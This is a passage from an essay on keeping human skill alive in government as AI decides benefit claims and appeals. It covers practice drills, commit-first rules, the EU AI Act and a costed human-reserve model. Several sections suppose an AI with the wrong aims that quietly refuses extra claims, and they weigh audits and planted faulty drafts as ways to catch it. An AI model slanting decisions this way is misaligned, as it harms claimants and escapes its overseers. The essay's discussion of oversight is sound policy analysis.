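A duty to be competent would also favour one kind of life over others. Someone who ignores the budget because she wants to paint, or because she cares for a disabled son, has not failed as a person. Such duties tend to fall hardest on people with the least time. Yao accepts that making people do every step unaided can penalise those who are disabled or poor. Vallor concludes in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) that the only acceptable use of AI is to support people's moral and intellectual growth. Taken literally,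 this would rule out an AI that only got claimants their money sooner.

This is a very strong case against compulsory expertise in drafting, administering and adjudicating. If the AI is capable and faithful, Mill's fifth step can't justify giving claimants worse rulings to educate someone else. The comparison with surgeons is weaker for setting aims, because a patient and her surgeon usually agree that she should get better, and she can refuse the operation. Residents disagree about the square, and the losing side has to live with the result. The argument from freedom also isn't an objection to *letting* people take part, since many may find it one of the better things in their lives.

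### What chess shows about expertise for its own sake

People can enjoy being good at something even when their skill isn't useful. Computers overtook the best human chess players in the late 1990s, and people still study the game, compete at it and watch others play. Professional Go players improved after programs surpassed them. Danaher explains that human players survived in chess because the game is a test of human ability, so a better machine doesn't make the contest pointless.

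He also reports that teams of humans and computers then played the best chess, which many people found reassuring. A human partner now adds little or nothing to the strongest programs. The more lasting lesson may be that top players made poor partners because they overruled the computer too often. An expert official who could overrule a better AI might likewise make its decisions worse.

Some people would enjoy studying government in the same way. Law students already argue imaginary cases in moot courts, and others spend weekends playing diplomats at model United Nations conferences. Mill's first step allows for a few such people, and chess suggests that he underestimated their number. But chess tournaments can ban computers without harming anyone. If AI decided appeals better than people did, an appeals office that banned it would harm claimants. Enthusiasts could still practise on imaginary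 or closed cases, where their mistakes wouldn't affect anyone else.

People who studied government as a hobby would choose the subjects that interested them. Plenty would study constitutional crises and peace talks, but very few would study the rules of evidence for housing benefit claims. Chess players all study the same game, whereas knowledge of government is spread over thousands of subjects, many of which nobody would learn for fun.

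A few enthusiasts would not be enough for self-government, though they could keep a tradition of political thought alive and explain the system to anyone who preferred to ask a person. If one adult in a thousand studied government seriously, a country with 50 million adults would have 50,000 such people. If they also made the decisions for everyone else, the result would be what Danaher, following Estlund, calls *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know more. It would be an odd version, because the AI would know more than they did. Even a thorough understanding of housing benefit wouldn't entitle them to decide on other people's behalf how generous it should be.

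## What could preserve human capability, and at what cost?

People who study government for pleasure won't practise deciding housing benefit claims, so an agency that wants staff who can still decide them has to arrange the practice itself. The agency can also change what it measures, when staff see the AI's answer and what information the AI gives them. A regulator could change the law or even limit how accurate the AI may be. All of these options have drawbacks, and most of the evidence for them is indirect.

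### Regular practice without the AI

Aviation has the longest record of asking people to practise tasks that a machine does for them. In an early safety alert, the FAA, America's aviation regulator, told airlines to give all their pilots chances to fly by hand, and noted that pilots on flights with extra crew may get few. In a second alert, it asked airlines to encourage manual flying on ordinary flights as well as in training (Werfelman, 2017). The FAA gave more detailed guidance in *Flightpath Management* (2022).

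The World Economic Forum piece on oversight presents manual flying practice as a model for office work, since pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot". On ordinary flights, though, this practice is mostly recommended rather than required. The European regulator, EASA, states that the recommendations in its bulletin on manual flying are not mandatory, and a paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes many pilots as reluctant or unable to practise. The paper also cites research by Haslbeck and Hörmann, in which co-pilots on the long-haul A340 generally had more difficulty with manual flying than those on the short-haul A320, who land far more often. This is consistent with the idea that practice preserves skill, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Practice costs airlines little because pilots can choose a clear day and an easy approach, with a colleague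 watching.

The US Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation in the late 1990s and began teaching it again in 2015, largely because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. Celestial navigation is a good fallback because nothing that disables the satellites affects the stars. By the same reasoning, a benefits office would need a procedure that works without the AI supplier or the network the AI runs on. But a single course probably isn't enough to maintain a skill, judging by how few medical students could still pass their first-aid test after two years.

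Few employers have tried anything similar. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 70 senior executives and found that only one company in ten had a company-wide strategy or targeted initiatives against deskilling. One Indian bank holds an AI-free session of case studies and design exercises on the first Friday of each month, but BCG doesn't report whether the sessions preserve skills. A referee would probably gain more from writing one ruling than from an afternoon of case studies.

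BCG also describes "AI failure drills", in which trainers show staff invented facts and odd answers to see how they respond. A public office could go further and switch its AI off for a day without warning. If it did this once in a 250-day working year, it would lose at most 0.4 per cent of its annual output, and managers would quickly learn whether anyone still knew the procedure. The office could also plant faulty drafts among the real ones, as airport security systems show screeners images of fake weapons. It would remove any that the referees missed before they reached a claimant. If the office planted one faulty draft every ten hours, a referee with a very accurate tool would still have a reason to keep looking. However, managers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

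### Deciding first, and earning access

An official can also write down her own decision before seeing the AI's. This *commit-first* rule keeps her practising and stops the AI's draft from pre-empting her investigation. Otherwise, a wrong draft could seriously mislead her. In an experiment cited by Margondai and colleagues, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they received wrong suggestions, supposedly from an AI. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

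Requiring people to attempt a task before they use AI is practical, at least in a test. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care doctors wrote a plan for each patient scenario, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their plan. This also gave the researchers an unaided answer for every scenario, so an agency that used the same method could measure its staff's skill during routine work. At Shell, according to BCG, junior staff must frame a problem and produce a baseline analysis before they use AI. BCG reports clearer reasoning and faster progress towards independent work, but gives no figures or comparison group.

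A referee who writes her own ruling before reading the AI's takes longer than she did before the agency bought the tool, so the rule makes more sense for a sample of cases than for all of them. She should also keep her ruling from the AI until it has produced its own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a doctor's opinion can lead an AI to make errors as well as help it avoid them.

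An employer can delay newcomers' access to AI until they can do the work alone. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position that doctors need basic competence before they use AI. Of the experts who voted on this statement, 93 per cent agreed, but Mori and colleagues acknowledge that no study directly supports the requirement, and they make no recommendation on when in training to introduce AI. Delaying access also slows trainees' work, which a manager judged on this year's output will notice.

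### Tools that hold back the answer

Another option is to change the tool. The students whose AI tutor supported their work instead of doing it for them largely escaped the harm that unrestricted access caused. BCG describes an information company whose in-house tools show staff where they need to use their own judgement rather than giving them the solution.

Such tools work only if people keep using them. In Liu and colleagues' second fractions trial, most participants who had AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and an official with a backlog will probably do the same if another tool allows it. An agency could offer a teaching mode for trainees and a fast mode for everyone else, so that only trainees are slowed down. But if the AI's aims are wrong, a teaching mode could make things worse by training newcomers to see its slanted reasons as normal.

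### Making the AI less accurate on purpose

Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the AI's accuracy, because long-run welfare in their knowledge-collapse model is highest at an intermediate level of accuracy. As the MIT Stone Center explains, a regulator would first impose a temporary moratorium to rebuild shared knowledge above its tipping point, and then cap accuracy permanently. A community still above the tipping point can skip the moratorium. The model represents the cap as random noise added to the AI's advice.

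The earlier worked example of that model shows who would lose from a cap on AI precision. Of the four precision levels compared, a precision of 1 gave the highest long-run welfare. The table compares a cap at that level with an uncapped AI that has a precision of 4.

| Generation | Both judgements right, no cap | Both judgements right, with cap |
|---|---|---|
| First with AI | 67% | 58% |
| Second | 57% | 54% |
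| Third | 52% | 53% |
| Long run | 40% | 52% |

Two generations would accept worse decisions so that later generations could have better ones. Acemoglu and colleagues judge a policy by its average welfare over an endless future, so a temporary loss, however large, doesn't affect their assessment. A government that cared about people alive now would find the policy much less attractive.

Kallel and El Louadi call deliberately making AI less accurate by adding noise politically infeasible, and would rather improve how people pool knowledge that someone has checked. They are probably right about the politics, because a minister would have to tell claimants that the state was deliberately giving them less accurate rulings, based on a model whose most important parameter nobody has measured. Adding noise also wouldn't correct an AI with the wrong aims, and might make its bias harder to detect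 among the random errors.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has three articles that come close to requiring human competence. Article 4 used to oblige organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulation's stated reason is that the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Even the old duty was about understanding AI, so a referee could have met it without being able to write a ruling.

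Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must make it possible for the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
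- stop the system safely.

None of these requirements applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses, such as access to essential public services and the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities have longer for systems they already use. A benefits tool that is in service before December 2027 and doesn't change significantly need not comply until 2 August 2030.

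From the same starting dates, Article 26 will require organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is the most useful of these provisions for preserving skill, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the overseers can do the work unaided. The World Economic Forum piece proposes that the rules should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system. In the Social Europe essay, Vladimír Šucha objects that the Act assesses AI systems one at a time, whereas an institution may come to depend on dozens of them, each harmless by itself.

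### Testing what staff can do unaided

Šucha's main proposal is a *dependency index*, the gap between how well an institution's staff perform with AI and how well they perform without it. If referees get 97 per cent of test cases right with AI and 90 per cent without it, the index is 7 points. He says almost no institution records this gap.

The index has a flaw, because it also rises when the AI improves. If a new version raises the referees' aided score to 99 per cent while their own skill stays the same, the index goes from 7 to 9. That rise does show that the office would lose more by switching off the AI. To find out whether skill is fading, the agency should track the unaided score separately.

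Doctors could start doing this now. In The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk advise colleagues to monitor their own detection rates with and without AI, which might reveal a decline early. This would be harder for an appeals office. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 94 to 90 per cent correct, it would need roughly 700 test rulings in each round, which at two hours each would take most of a full-time worker's year. It would also need old cases where experienced people agree on the right answer, and there may be few of those for judgements about a witness's credibility.

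Test results matter only if managers act on them. BCG reports that managers at France's data protection authority assess whether staff can challenge an AI's output as well as use it. This gives ambitious officials a career reason to maintain their expertise, which most agencies don't offer.

### When human involvement makes decisions worse

The most serious objection to all this is that people may make a good AI's decisions worse. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example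 in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. People were poor at judging when to trust the AI rather than themselves.

Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier study. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second estimate comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Singh and colleagues cite a similar result in medicine, from a randomised trial in which access to a language model didn't improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

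This is a problem for any rule that requires a person to review every decision, as Nevada's does. If the AI is better than the referee, her corrections will introduce more errors than they remove unless she knows when not to correct it. But Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They ran many such comparisons and treat this one as a lead for future experiments. If the finding holds, it would suggest leaving the hearing to the referee and the legal search to the AI.

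The experiments also don't test the two main reasons for keeping people involved. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or whether people keep their skills. And an average score on a task with a known right answer can't show whether people would notice an AI pursuing the wrong aims.

### A benefits agency that keeps 5 per cent of cases for people

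The following example is hypothetical. An agency decides 100,000 claims a year with AI and reserves 5 per cent of them, chosen at random, for staff who work without it. The assumptions are:

- The agency has 125 trained staff who normally do other work, and each decides 40 claims a year.
- The AI gets 2 per cent of claims wrong and practised staff get 6 per cent wrong.
- A wrong decision does £1,000 of harm.
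- Each claim takes a person two hours, which costs £60.
- There is a 5 per cent chance each year that the AI fails for three months. The 125 staff would then work full time on the 25,000 claims that arrived.
- Without regular practice, they would get another 20 per cent of those claims wrong.

The reserve costs £500,000 a year, made up of £300,000 in staff time and £200,000 from 200 extra wrong decisions. In a failure, practice would prevent 5,000 wrong decisions, worth £5 million. With a 5 per cent annual chance of failure, the expected benefit is £250,000 a year, so the agency makes a net loss of £250,000 a year by keeping the reserve. The table changes one assumption at a time.

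| Assumption | Lower value | Net yearly result | Higher value | Net yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between staff and AI error rates (4 points) | 2 points | −£150,000 | 8 points | −£450,000 |
| Cost of staff time per claim (£60) | £30 | −£100,000 | £120 | −£550,000 |
| Harm from a wrong decision (£1,000) | £500 | −£275,000 | £2,000 | −£200,000 |
| Extra errors by staff out of practice (20 points) | 10 points | −£375,000 | 40 points | £0 |
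| Chance of a long failure each year (5%) | 1% | −£450,000 | 20% | +£500,000 |

Whether the reserve is worth its cost depends mainly on the chance of a long failure, which would have to be above 10 per cent a year. The agency can only guess at that chance, and reasonable guesses could differ a hundredfold. It could measure most of the other numbers within about a year, probably to within about a factor of two. The harm from a wrong decision hardly changes the result because it affects both sides of the calculation.

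The reserve is worth more if the AI might have the wrong aims. Suppose the AI starts wrongly refusing an extra 3 per cent of all claims, which does £3 million of harm a year. If it also decides the reserved claims in the background, and staff's own mistakes are split evenly between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, it will refuse about 350 claims that staff approved and approve only about 200 that staff refused. The agency would notice this difference, and finding the bias after one year instead of five would save £12 million. Even a 2 per cent yearly chance of such a bias would bring the reserve close to breaking even. But a random sample of about 1,100 claims would reveal the same bias, so this risk supports auditing 1 per cent of cases and doesn't by itself justify reserving 5 per cent.

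If the AI is capable and faithful, and no outside event disables it, 200 people a year would get a wrong decision so that officials could keep a skill nobody needed.

The agency can avoid most of that harm by letting the AI's decision take effect and using the staff's decision only for practice and comparison. The cost would fall to £300,000, and the reserve would pay for itself at a 6 per cent chance of failure. However, staff might try less hard, since people tend to put in more effort when their own choice will stand. The approach also doesn't suit hearings, because a referee can't fairly question the same witness twice for practice. There, the agency could ask claimants to volunteer to have a person decide, which some would prefer even if the AI makes fewer mistakes.

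All these figures are based on the assumption that 40 claims a year are enough to keep someone competent. No study has established the minimum for this kind of work, and it could easily be 10 or 200.

### Who needs to keep which skills?

A government doesn't need to preserve every skill in every official, because the reasons for maintaining expertise apply to different people, and some reasons apply to very few.

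| Who | What they need to be able to do | How they could stay able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Say what they want from government and challenge a decision | Schooling, votes on real questions, appeals that can change a rule |
| A front-line reserve | Decide ordinary cases unaided | A few cases a month, plus unannounced drills |
| Independent auditors | Spot a slant across thousands of rulings | Full-time work on random samples |
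| Senior advisers | Notice which option is missing | Writing their own options before seeing the AI's |
| A core of drafters and negotiators | Do the whole job and teach it | Some real bills and talks each year without AI |

Keeping skilled auditors is probably the best value, because a small team can check an AI that serves the whole country. They also need independence, because the officials who saw the error in Robodebt couldn't stop it.

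Šucha would decide in advance which of a senior adviser's tasks AI may take over. He considers AI safe for screening sources and for forecasts that people can check against events each day. He wouldn't let it draft the options in a minister's brief, because the wording affects which policies seem possible and later events won't show that a better option was missing. This restriction would make advice slower, and possibly worse if the AI would have thought of more options. An adviser would avoid much of that loss by writing her own list before reading the AI's.

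The core of drafters and negotiators exists mainly to make recovery possible. In the pessimistic model of relearning, an office that keeps even a little skill recovers years sooner than one that keeps none. The core has to be large enough to survive a few retirements, and some of its members should be young. Most other officials could forget how to calculate an entitlement by hand, as long as the people in the reserve still know how.
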